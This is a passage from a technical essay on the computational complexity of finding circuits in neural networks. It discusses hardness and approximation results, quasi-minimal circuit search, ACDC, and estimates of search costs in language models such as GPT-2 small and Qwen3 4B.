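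Both proofs work with a single input neuron. For patching, one input neuron can feed all the copies, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The copies then have the same values as before, so the rest of the proof is unchanged, and the star needs only 17 neurons. For clamping, we can set $r = 0$ and use the ablation network, which has one input neuron. Clamping that neuron to 0 leaves the output at 0, so a solution still requires a clique.

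The growing biases are not essential either. In the patching network for a graph of $m$ points, we can divide all the biases and the AND neurons' incoming weights by $m$. Every value from the AND neurons onward then shrinks by the same factor, so the output keeps its sign, and no weight or bias exceeds 1. In the subset-sum network for necessary circuits, we can similarly divide the output neurons' incoming weights and biases by the weight of $v$, which makes them all at most 1. Therefore, unless FPT equals W[1], none of the four queries is FPT even when depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases and $k$ are all bounded.

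All these networks are wide, so they do not show whether the queries become easier in narrow networks with many layers.

### Searching small networks

As with sufficient circuits, the known tractable cases need a bound on the total number of neurons, or on both depth and width. With $h$ hidden neurons, one can try all $2^h$ subsets for ablation, clamping or patching. Clamping may also involve input neurons, each of which doubles the number of sets to try.

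For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues compare every candidate set with every sufficient circuit, which can take up to $4^h$ comparisons, or about $10^{12}$ for 20 hidden neurons. A table avoids most of these comparisons. We first run all $2^h$ circuits and mark the sufficient ones. Then, going from small sets to large ones, we mark every set from which removing one neuron leaves a marked set. A candidate is necessary exactly when the set of all other hidden neurons is unmarked. For 20 hidden neurons, this takes about a million runs and ten million lookups.

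In a larger network, an analyst can restrict the search to a chosen region $H$, as with robustness. Ablation, clamping and patching then take at most $2^{|H|}$ runs for each input, however large the rest of the network is. This restriction does not make the search for necessary circuits tractable, because checking whether the single neuron $v$ is necessary is already coNP-hard.

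## Approximate answers and less demanding queries

An analyst may not need the smallest circuit, since one that is 5 per cent larger would usually explain the behaviour just as well. An algorithm that occasionally fails could also be useful. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask whether the hard queries become tractable when an algorithm may miss the optimum.

### Circuits that are nearly the smallest

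An algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal size in three ways:

- *Additive error.* The answer has at most $c$ neurons more than the smallest one, for some fixed $c$.
- *Constant factor.* The answer has at most $c$ times as many neurons as the smallest one.
- *Approximation scheme.* For every percentage of error, however small, some polynomial-time algorithm stays within it. The running time may rise steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

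A proof that no constant factor is possible is the strongest negative result, because it also rules out the other two guarantees. A proof that no approximation scheme exists is weaker, because an algorithm that always stays within a factor of two could still exist. It does rule out an additive guarantee, since an additive error of $c$ is at most 1 per cent of any circuit with $100c$ neurons or more, and exhaustive search can find smaller circuits in polynomial time.

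For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove only the weaker result. They turn a graph into a network with one neuron for each vertex, two for each edge, one input neuron and one output neuron. A sufficient circuit must keep the input and output neurons, both neurons of every edge, and the vertex neurons of a vertex cover. The house graph has five vertices and six edges, so its network has 19 neurons. Its smallest vertex cover has three vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 12 + 3 + 2 = 17 neurons.

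If no point has more than three lines, a cover of $k$ points covers at most $3k$ lines, so the smallest circuit has at most $7k + 2$ neurons. A circuit within 1 per cent of the smallest would therefore give a vertex cover within 9 per cent of the smallest. Vertex cover has no approximation scheme on such graphs unless P = NP, so the circuit query has none either.

This network does not rule out a constant-factor approximation, because the neurons for the lines make up most of every circuit. If every point has at least one line, the whole network is less than twice the size of its smallest sufficient circuit, so an algorithm could return the whole network and stay within a factor of two. The proof has the same gap as the counting result, because it needs a connection requirement that the formal definition omits.

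A different network, built from the hitting set problem, closes the gap and rules out approximation within any constant factor. For each object, $t$ neurons with the value 1 feed an object neuron with a bias of $-(t-1)$, which is active only if the circuit keeps all $t$. Each set has an output neuron with a bias of −1/2, and the object neurons of its members connect to it with weight 1. The full network outputs 1 everywhere, and a circuit does so only if the objects whose neurons it keeps in full hit every set.

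Each object now accounts for $t + 1$ neurons. If $t$ exceeds the number of sets, there are fewer input and output neurons in total than neurons for one object. A circuit at most $c$ times the size of the smallest circuit then gives a hitting set at most $2c$ times the size of the smallest hitting set. Hitting set has no constant-factor approximation algorithm unless P = NP, so the same holds for the sufficient-circuit query.

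The published hardness result for patching already extends to approximate answers. In the dominating set network, the number of patched neurons equals the number of chosen points, with no fixed number of extra neurons that could mask an approximation error. Chen and Lin proved in 2019 that no algorithm finds dominating sets within any constant factor in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$ unless FPT equals W[1]. Limiting the size of the patch therefore doesn't make patching tractable, even if we also accept ten times too many neurons.

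| Query | Guarantee that the published proofs exclude | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | approximation scheme | P ≠ NP |
| Ablation, clamping, patching | any constant factor | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Necessary circuit | any constant factor | P ≠ NP |

Adolfi and colleagues' summary table lists the approximation of circuit robustness as open. For a whole network, however, the largest $k$ for which the answer to the robustness query is "yes" is one less than the size of the smallest ablation. An algorithm that found this $k$ within a fixed additive error would approximate the size of the smallest ablation within a constant factor, which the result for ablation rules out.

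Adolfi and colleagues suggest, as future work, relaxing the requirement on the output instead of the size, because a circuit might only need to come close to the network's output. In the clique construction, however, the search stays as hard as before for every tolerance below 1. Two extra neurons before the output can cap the count of active lines, so that the full network outputs exactly 1 and any circuit with too few active lines outputs 0.

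### Algorithms that are usually right

Adolfi and colleagues also conclude that three kinds of probabilistic algorithm do not exist for the hard queries. The first always runs in polynomial time but gives wrong answers on a small number of instances. The second makes random choices, always runs in polynomial time, and is correct with high probability on every instance. The third is always correct and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

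The result about rare errors is that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem errs on only polynomially many instances of each length. But there are $2^n$ instances of $n$ bits, so the number of failures can grow faster than any polynomial and still be a tiny fraction of the instances. For example, an algorithm that failed on $2^{100}$ of the $2^{10{,}000}$ instances of 10,000 bits would almost always be right at that length. The theorem therefore does not rule out an algorithm that succeeds on nearly all networks.

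For the two randomized kinds, the usual argument also depends on the conjecture, which most theorists believe, that randomness does not enlarge the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

### Handing the search to a satisfiability solver

When a local query is NP-complete, an analyst can translate it into a formula for a SAT solver. These solvers try partial assignments, and when one fails, they add a clause that excludes similar failures.

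For the clique network of the house, the formula has one variable for each hidden neuron that states whether the circuit keeps it, and another that states whether it is active. The neuron for the line AB gives the condition

$$a_{AB} \iff k_{AB} \wedge a_A \wedge a_B,$$

where $k$ stands for "kept" and $a$ for "active". Further clauses require at least three active lines and at most six kept hidden neurons. A solver finds the triangle. If we lower the limit to five, it reports that no assignment exists, which proves that the circuit of eight neurons has minimum size.

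When activations can take values other than 0 and 1, the formula represents them in binary and encodes the additions and multiplications. With 8-bit weights and 128 neurons per layer, each layer makes the numbers about 15 bits longer. For a list of inputs, the formula needs one copy of the activity variables per input, but all copies share the variables that mark which neurons are kept. For robustness, the solver looks for a deletion that changes the output, and the answer is "yes" if it proves that none exists.

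A solver can still take exponential time after the translation, and it probably would on a large clique network. Its advantage over a heuristic is that, when it finishes, it has either found a circuit or proved that none exists.

For a Sigma-2-complete query, the formula would have to require a correct output on every input. Using one copy of the network per input takes 1,024 copies for ten Boolean input neurons, which may be manageable, but more than a billion for 30. Translating the query this way is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of Boolean input neurons, although the global query itself is not (unless FPT equals W[1]). No translation of polynomial size exists unless NP equals Sigma-2. With more input neurons, one can use solvers for formulas that contain both "there exists" and "for all", or alternate between a SAT solver and a verifier.

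### Finding one indispensable neuron

Adolfi and colleagues define a much less demanding query that can be solved in polynomial time. The goal is to find a *quasi-minimal circuit*, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known *breaking point*, a neuron whose removal makes that circuit fail. The other neurons need not be breaking points.

Binary search finds such a circuit. We put the hidden neurons in any order and consider the networks left after removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The full network passes, and we assume that the network without hidden neurons fails. We test the network halfway between these two, and it replaces whichever one had the same result. We repeat this step until the passing and failing networks differ by one neuron.

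In one example, eight hidden neurons all have the value 1. Their weights to the output, in the order the neurons are removed, are 1, −2, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 2. The output bias is −1.

| Step | Neurons removed | Output neuron computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1 | passes |
| Start | all eight | −1 | fails |
| 1 | first four | 2 | passes |
| 2 | first six | 0 | fails |
| 3 | first five | 1 | passes |

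The search returns the last three neurons, with the sixth as the breaking point. It took two initial tests and three more. Searching a thousand hidden neurons takes about ten tests, and searching a million takes about twenty.

The method works without monotonicity, the property that adding neurons never breaks a sufficient circuit. This network is not monotone, because removing only the first neuron makes it fail and removing the second as well makes it pass again. Still, any sequence that starts with a pass and ends with a failure must contain a pass followed directly by a failure. The method finds such a pair by halving the sequence with each test, keeping a pass at one end and a failure at the other.

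The algorithm depends on the assumption that the emptied network fails to reproduce the original output. Adolfi and colleagues treat this failure as guaranteed, but in the toy network with $x = 0$, every circuit outputs 0, so none has a breaking point. Hadad and colleagues state the assumption explicitly in their version of the algorithm. If the emptied network does reproduce the output, it is already the smallest sufficient circuit. Any breaking point must then come from a deletion that changes the output, and searching for such a deletion is the ablation query without a size limit.

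The guarantee does little to limit circuit size. In the eight-neuron example, the last neuron is sufficient by itself, so two of the three returned neurons are unnecessary. One of these, the sixth neuron, is the breaking point, and it is needed only while the seventh, which has a negative weight, stays in the circuit. If we remove neurons in the opposite order, the search returns the entire network, because every network it tests fails. A good order, such as one that uses gradients to remove the least influential neurons first, may give smaller circuits, but this is not guaranteed.

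A breaking point of the circuit can also be unnecessary in the full network. In the toy network with $x = 1$, the order $r$, $p$, $q$ gives the circuit that keeps $p$ and $q$, with $p$ as its breaking point. Deleting $p$ from the full network does not change the output, because $r$ remains.

Adolfi and colleagues describe the global version of this query as open. The same search solves it with about $\log_2 n$ calls to a verifier. With $i$ Boolean input neurons, the search needs about $2^i \log_2 n$ comparisons, so the query is FPT in $i$ if the emptied network fails on at least one input vector.

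### Quasi-minimal patches and gnostic neurons

The patching version runs in the other direction, from no neurons patched to all hidden neurons patched, and looks for a neuron whose addition produces the target output $M(y)$. Patching every hidden neuron always produces this output, because the output neuron then receives the same values as in the run on $y$. The search also requires the unpatched network to give an output other than $M(y)$ on at least one of the listed inputs.

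In the star network, suppose the order begins with the copies of the four outer points, followed by the centre's copy and the other ten hidden neurons. Four tests lead to a patch of the four outer copies, with the fourth as its breaking point. The patch fails without that neuron, but patching the centre's copy alone would have been enough.

*Gnostic neurons*, also known as grandmother neurons or concept neurons, respond to one kind of input and not to another. Given two sets of inputs, $X$ and $Y$, a threshold $t$ and a number $k$, the task is to find at least $k$ neurons whose activation is at least $t$ on every input in $X$ and below $t$ on every input in $Y$. If each set contains 1,000 images, we can run the network 2,000 times to get all the activations, then check each neuron separately. In the toy network with $X = \{1\}$, $Y = \{0\}$ and $t = 2$, $r$ is the only hidden neuron that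 qualifies.

This query is easy because it considers each neuron separately. For the same reason, it does not show that a neuron matters, since a neuron can respond perfectly to pictures of dogs and have no influence on the output. Adolfi and colleagues note that the query stays tractable if each neuron must also affect the behaviour when silenced or activated, which takes only a few more runs per neuron. Finding a small group of neurons that has an effect only in combination is again the ablation problem.

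### Does ACDC find quasi-minimal circuits?

ACDC, a widely used method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that changes the behaviour only slightly. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it cannot be expected to solve the hard circuit queries, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why its circuits can look useful yet contain superfluous parts, fail on other inputs and vary with the settings of the analysis.

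A network with three hidden neurons shows that the claim does not hold in general. The neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the value 1 and connect to the output with weights 2, 2 and −2, and the output bias is −1. The full network computes 1. A method that tries each neuron once in this order keeps $a$ and $b$, because removing either gives −1. It then removes $c$, which raises the value to 3 and leaves the output at 1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ from the final circuit leaves the value at 1, so neither is a breaking point and the circuit is not quasi-minimal.

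Hadad and colleagues prove the more careful statement that, if the empty circuit fails, a single pass *visits* a quasi-minimal circuit, because at some point it must reject a removal. In the example, this happens at the first step, when the circuit is still the whole network. A program could save the current circuit and the rejected neuron at that step and answer the quasi-minimal query without extra computation, though the saved circuit would be larger than the one the pass finally returns.

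ACDC departs further from the formal query because it evaluates each removal by how much worse the current circuit becomes. Small losses can add up, so the final circuit may differ from the full model by more than the limit for a single step. Adolfi and colleagues plausibly describe the kind of guarantee such methods can offer, but ACDC as it stands does not provide it.

### Four kinds of minimality

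Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with their six-component XOR network. The component $v_1$ carries the input $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each carry $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each carry $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the network outputs $x_2$.

| Kind | Guarantee | Example | Tests for $n$ components |
|---|---|---|---|
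| Quasi-minimal | removing one known component breaks the circuit | all six | about $\log_2 n$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | at most about $n^2/2$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | $n$ with monotonicity |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller faithful circuit exists | $v_1$ | exponential in the worst case |

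The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, $v_1$ to $v_5$, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of these five breaks it. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because it depends on $v_1$ but not on $v_6$.

To find a locally minimal circuit, an algorithm repeats the one-at-a-time pass until a whole pass removes nothing. In the three-neuron network, a second pass removes $a$, and the circuit that keeps only $b$ is locally minimal. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most about 500,000 tests, which for a query about one input is about eight minutes at a thousand runs per second. An analyst can therefore ask for considerably more than one breaking point and still get an answer in polynomial time.

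A locally minimal circuit can still contain neurons that can be removed only as a group. In the example, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is enough. Testing all groups of up to $j$ neurons would catch more of these cases, but takes on the order of $n^j$ tests per pass.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal circuit (which they call minimal) within a size bound is NP-hard, and they list the version without a bound as open. A small change to the subset-sum network shows that this version is NP-hard too. For example, suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 6 and 9, which sum to 22, and the target is 8. Each number has a hidden neuron with the value 1 that adds the number to a total, and one more hidden neuron subtracts 22 − 8 = 14. Two output neurons test whether the total is above 7.5 and below 8.5.

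The full network totals 22 − 14 = 8 and passes both tests. A smaller circuit that keeps the subtracting neuron totals less than 8 and fails, and one without it passes only if its numbers add up to 8. The only minimal circuit therefore keeps 2 and 6. If no selection of numbers added up to 8, the full network would be minimal. An algorithm that always returned a minimal circuit would therefore solve subset sum. The one-at-a-time method stops at the full network because removing any one neuron makes the circuit fail.

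With monotonicity, one pass is enough, because a neuron that is necessary when tested stays necessary as the circuit shrinks. Hadad and colleagues' stricter test over whole regions guarantees monotonicity, but finding a circuit of minimum size still requires their hitting-set method.

Monotonicity requires solving a verification problem for every test, so the number of tests matters much more. In a comparison on handwritten digits, binary search finished first but left the largest circuits, while the slower single pass found smaller ones.

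In the experiment with sampled and verified deletions, all the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a small region around the sampled inputs, but only 10 to 47 per cent of the circuits found by sampling did, depending on the dataset. On the digit dataset, verified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for circuits found by sampling. When the permitted change to each pixel was five times larger, the verified circuits averaged 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so only about two could be removed.

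## How large these quantities are in real analyses

Language models have far more parts than the networks on which anyone has verified circuits, but the number depends on what the analyst counts as a unit. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block with 3,072 hidden neurons. This gives 144 units if the analyst counts heads, or 36,864 if the analyst counts MLP neurons.

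Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced by hand how this model chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. Their circuit has 26 heads, or 18 per cent of the model's heads. They also recorded the position in the sentence at which each head matters, and the circuit includes only 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a position.

Testing every subset of the 144 heads would take $2^{144}$ runs, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, for a single prompt. There are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ sets of exactly 26 heads, so we cannot determine by exhaustive search whether a smaller circuit exists. Searching for at most three heads whose removal changes the output requires testing only 497,784 sets, which takes about eight minutes at a thousand runs per second. At the same rate, testing all subsets of 20 heads chosen beforehand, about a million, takes 17 minutes.

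This advantage quickly disappears with finer units. The figure of 1.1 per cent implies roughly 2,400 head-position pairs, and testing every set of up to three pairs would take almost four weeks.

### Coarse and fine units in current models

Recent work uses larger models but mostly keeps the coarse units. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, describes a circuit's nodes as typically attention heads or larger submodules such as an MLP block. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used this benchmark, describes nodes the same way and lists four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

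Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined five models of two to four billion weights at both levels. The models have between 234 (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B) units if the units are heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are MLP neurons. The next table shows how long it would take to test every set of at most three units on one prompt, again at a thousand runs per second.

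| Model and unit | Units | Sets of at most three | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heads | 144 | 497,784 | 8 minutes |
| Gemma 2 2B, heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 2.1 million | 36 minutes |
| Qwen3 4B, heads and MLP blocks | 1,188 | 279 million | 3 days |
| GPT-2 small, MLP neurons | 36,864 | $8 \times 10^{12}$ | 265 years |
| Qwen3 4B, MLP neurons | 350,208 | $7 \times 10^{15}$ | 227,000 years |

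Li and Subramani extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts per task. Running every candidate set on all 1,000 prompts would take six days for the heads of GPT-2 small and nine years for the components of Qwen3 4B. If the same set has to work on every prompt, the search can reject a set at its first failure, which usually saves most of this time.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, even with each MLP layer treated as a single node and each head as four. Trying every set of three connections would take about 2,600 years. Sun cites Adolfi and colleagues' hardness result and avoids the search by scoring each connection by how much performance changes when it alone is removed. When the analysis needs a definite circuit, Sun takes the 200 with the highest scores. This is fast, but it can miss components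 that matter only in combination, like the neurons in the ablation network for the house graph.

Coarse units make the search feasible, but the resulting circuits may explain little. Li and Subramani tested whether removing a task's circuit lowers accuracy on that task more than removing other tasks' circuits. When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. The circuits of different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

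Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani scored the units separately for each prompt, kept the top 10 per cent, and looked for units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. With the first scoring method, these recurring units made up a median of 89 per cent of a prompt's circuit at the coarse level and 4 per cent at the neuron level. Finding a small neuron-level circuit may therefore be realistic for a single prompt even when it isn't for the whole task.

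### Reported circuit sizes

Published circuit sizes are upper bounds on the size of the smallest circuit, because finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which scores every connection and then takes the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserves enough of the behaviour, generally at least 80 per cent. A set that doesn't follow the ranking might preserve as much with far fewer connections.

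The tolerance also matters when comparing circuit sizes across models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for answering factual questions with 312 nodes in Llama-7B and 489 in Llama-70B. The larger model has ten times as many weights but its circuit has only 57 per cent more nodes, though that circuit also preserves less of the behaviour (81 per cent, compared with 85). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short descriptions, the Llama-7B circuit has 734 nodes and 18,456 connections and preserves 74 per cent.

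Circuits often make up a smaller share of larger models. In the circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted, the share of connections fell from 30.9 per cent in Pythia-70m to 2.8 per cent in Pythia-1.4b, although Pythia-1b, at 9.1 per cent, had a larger share than the smaller Pythia-410m. The running times depend on the circuit's absolute size, so a falling share reduces them only if it falls faster than the model grows.

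In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used learned features instead of neurons. These features are the units of a substitute they trained for a model's MLP blocks, and they often correspond to recognizable concepts. For Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained substitutes with up to 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at each token. An *attribution graph* shows how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Even after pruning, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

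The smallest circuits come from models trained in a way that favors small circuits. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, has 7 nodes and 4 connections in its simplified form. Nodes in these models can be as small as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head.

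Once a heuristic has found a circuit this small, exhaustive search becomes useful again. Testing every subset of the circuit shows whether it contains a smaller one that also works.

| Circuit | Units | Subsets | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth, weight-sparse model | 7 | 128 | 0.1 seconds |
| Closing a string, weight-sparse model | 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| Top tenth of the components of Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 8.4 million | 2.3 hours |
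| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | 26 | 67 million | 19 hours |
| Top tenth of the components of Qwen3 4B | 119 | $7 \times 10^{35}$ | out of reach |
| Attribution graph with 200 nodes | 200 | $10^{60}$ | out of reach |

This check would be worth running routinely on the weight-sparse circuits, because Gao and colleagues report that their pruning method often leaves superfluous nodes, which they removed by hand. But the check cannot rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the model. If the MLP layers have the usual GPT-2 proportions, a model of the size they typically used (8 layers and a width of 2,048) has roughly 180,000 nodes and about $10^{33}$ possible sets of seven nodes.

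### Parameters that are small enough in practice

The robustness algorithm for a chosen region fits real analyses best, provided that the region has at most 20 or 30 units. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads in GPT-2 small and left one such region, the eleven MLP blocks after the first, largely unexplored. In early tests, the model still chose names well when they removed any one of these blocks, but it failed when they removed all eleven. The smallest damaging set therefore has between two and eleven blocks. Testing all 2,048 subsets takes two seconds per prompt, or 34 minutes for a thousand prompts.

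Bounds on the number of units to remove or patch are also useful if the units are heads or blocks and the bound is two or three. Reported sufficient circuits are too large to find by enumerating subsets in this way, even in GPT-2 small.

Depth is small, at 12 layers in GPT-2 small and 36 in Qwen3 4B, but the search is hard even for shallow networks. Width is far too large for the table algorithm, which is impractical at a width of 30, while an MLP block has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small and 9,728 in Qwen3 4B. Searching a whole language model is also infeasible, even with attention heads as units.

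Global queries are also infeasible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{70}$ possible prompts of 15 tokens. Analysts instead choose a task and sample prompts from it, as Wang and colleagues did with 15 sentence templates.

### Running times with a verifier

Verification covers continuous regions of inputs, but so far only for small image models. Hadad and colleagues used batches of three images in their main experiments. The third column gives the average time their greedy search took per circuit when the verifier had to cover small changes to the images. The last column is for a different guarantee, in which the removed units may take any values they could have for inputs in such a region.

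| Model | Units | Changed images | Changed values of removed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 filters | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |

These times depend on a 45-second cut-off for the main search phase of each verification query. In the experiment with changed images, 1 to 5 per cent of the final robustness checks on circuits found by sampling ended without an answer.

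Even an exhaustive search with a verifier is realistic for the runway model. The greedy search took about 22 seconds per filter, and at that rate, verifying all 256 subsets of the eight filters would take less than two hours. The digit network's 24 hidden neurons have about 17 million subsets. Checking every subset on a few given images is easy, but verifying every subset at 20 seconds each would take more than ten years.

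Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, but they expect verifiers to scale further. The digit network has about 10,500 weights, while the smallest of the five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison has about two billion. This gap is large even for a greedy search that needs only one query per unit.

### Hardness in transformers

Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results apply to transformers because transformers contain MLPs. Their conclusion about hardness is right, but the argument needs another step. An MLP block in a transformer has only one hidden layer, and for a network with one hidden layer and one output, the sorting method quickly finds the smallest sufficient circuit.

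Two consecutive blocks are enough to make the search hard. Every head and MLP block in a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, the *residual stream*, that later layers take as input. To build the clique network inside a transformer, we set all attention weights to zero and let the hidden neurons of the first MLP block stand for points and those of the second for lines. The residual stream carries the points' values from the first block to the second. The smallest circuit again corresponds to a clique.

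Real transformers also rescale the residual stream and often use smoother activation functions than $\max(0, z)$. The problem remains hard with both changes. A large constant entry in the residual stream keeps the rescaling almost fixed, and large weights make the smoother functions behave nearly like $\max(0, z)$ at the few values that occur in the construction. If the output threshold is halfway between the two relevant counts, the remaining errors are too small to change the output.

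The construction treats neurons as units, so we use a reduction from the hitting set problem to show that a search over heads is also hard. Each set has an entry in the residual stream, and each head in one layer stands for an object and adds 1 to the entry of every set that contains it. The next MLP block, which counts as one unit, checks that every entry is at least 1. A smallest set of heads that preserves the output corresponds to a smallest hitting set, so this query is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard in the number of heads kept.

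Transformers apply the same weights at every position in the text. This weight sharing does not make the worst case easier, because both constructions work with a single-token prompt, but it does affect the number of choices in practice. Gao and colleagues remove a node at all positions at once, which keeps the search much smaller than if they treated each position separately.

Many recent models also share weights between heads. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads use the same keys and values, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that this design produces more tractable circuits at scale, though it uses "tractable" as a practical judgement, not in the FPT sense. Treating each group as one unit would reduce Qwen3 4B from 1,188 units to 324, and would cut the time needed to test all sets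 of at most three from three days to about an hour and a half.

The results for MLPs apply most directly to attribution graphs. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values in the original model. They describe what remains as a very large fully connected network whose only nonlinear steps are the activations of the features.

A circuit in this network may differ from the mechanism in the original model. Replacing the MLP blocks of a small test model with the learned features, without any correction, left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the tested cases. The graphs add correction terms that restore the exact output on the given prompt, but these terms do not explain how the model produced it. The graphs also do not show why attention moved information from one position to another. A later update in the Transformer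 Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes a method for decomposing attention.

### Algorithms that carry over

An algorithm is easy to apply to transformers if it only needs to run the model with some units removed, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside a unit. Exhaustive search within a region, enumeration of small sets, and binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit all work this way.

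The algorithms based on width and treewidth rely on the layered structure of an MLP, which the residual stream disrupts. For GPT-2 small, their tables would have to distinguish the possible states of the 768 numbers in the residual stream at every position. With 16 bits per number, a single position has $2^{12{,}288}$ possible states.

Connections that skip layers made up 62 per cent of the circuit that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-70m and 89 per cent of the one they found in Pythia-410m. An algorithm that passed information only between neighbouring layers would miss most of these connections unless it carried the earlier values along.

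The sorting method does not apply directly either. It requires each hidden neuron to add a fixed amount to the output, but rescaling makes each contribution depend on all the others. If the analyst fixes the rescaling at its original value, as attribution graphs do, sorting works again for units that affect the output only directly.

### Few active units

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have structure that makes general circuit queries easier. They still recommend looking for such structure so that algorithms can exploit it, and they name redundancy as a possible example. More recent work on features and sparse weights suggests some specific quantities to try.

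One such quantity is the number of units active on a given prompt. Of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, only about a hundred are active at each token, so a prompt of ten tokens has around a thousand active features.

The number of active neurons alone does not make the sufficient-circuit query FPT (unless FPT equals W[1]). We can add a neuron that holds all the point neurons of a clique network at 0, and let the full network produce its output by a separate route that needs slightly more neurons than the clique circuit. The number of active neurons then depends only on the clique size. But a circuit can leave out the suppressing neuron and use the clique network, so finding the smallest circuit still requires finding a clique.

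A circuit of this kind would be a poor explanation, because it uses neurons that are inactive when the full network processes the input. If we allow only active neurons in the circuit, the query becomes FPT in their number $a$, because there are at most $2^a$ subsets to test. A thousand active features are still far too many to test every subset, but testing all sets of at most three takes about two days per prompt.

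### Few connections per unit

Weight sparsity is a more promising parameter. In an MLP, a neuron in a circuit can affect the output only if a path through the circuit leads from it to an output neuron. Every hidden neuron in the smallest circuit therefore has such a path, so we can build every candidate backwards from the output, each time adding a neuron that feeds one already chosen.

Suppose that the network has one output neuron, that each neuron has at most $d$ incoming connections, and that the circuit has $k$ neurons besides the inputs. The number of candidates is then at most

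$$\frac{1}{(d-1)k+1}\binom{dk}{k},$$

which does not depend on the size of the network. The local sufficient-circuit query is therefore FPT in circuit size and incoming connections together, with any depth or width. (The argument extends to several outputs, because the circuit must contain them all and its size therefore bounds their number.) The clique network escapes this bound because its output neuron has one incoming connection for every line of the graph.

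For $k = 7$, the bound gives these numbers:

| Incoming connections per neuron | Candidates | Time at a thousand runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 232,000 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | about 19 million | 5 hours |
| 50 | about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ | 11 years |

The circuits of Gao and colleagues suggest that trained weight-sparse models cover much of this range. In the string-closing circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, about ten each. In the nesting circuit, six channels have 283 such connections, nearly fifty each. These counts include outgoing connections, so there are fewer incoming ones. But a node that reads from the residual stream receives input from every earlier node that writes to the same entry, which can add many indirect connections.

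Sparsity also seems to make circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues pruned sparse and dense models of similar ability and found circuits about 16 times smaller in the sparse ones. The pruning method was a heuristic, so the ratio between the true minimum sizes could be different. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

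Ordinary language models are dense, so none of this shows that they have few connections per unit. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Weight-sparse models are also still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between the two, so that changing one node in the sparse model could steer the dense one. The early results cover two simple tasks in a four-layer dense model.

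### Redundancy

Redundancy would help the search for a sufficient circuit if many small sets worked equally well. If a share $\delta$ of all sets within the size bound is sufficient, random sampling finds one after about $1/\delta$ draws on average, however large the model is. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, so trained models do contain some redundancy, but this finding doesn't establish how large $\delta$ is, because a model can have several backups and still need most of its other heads.

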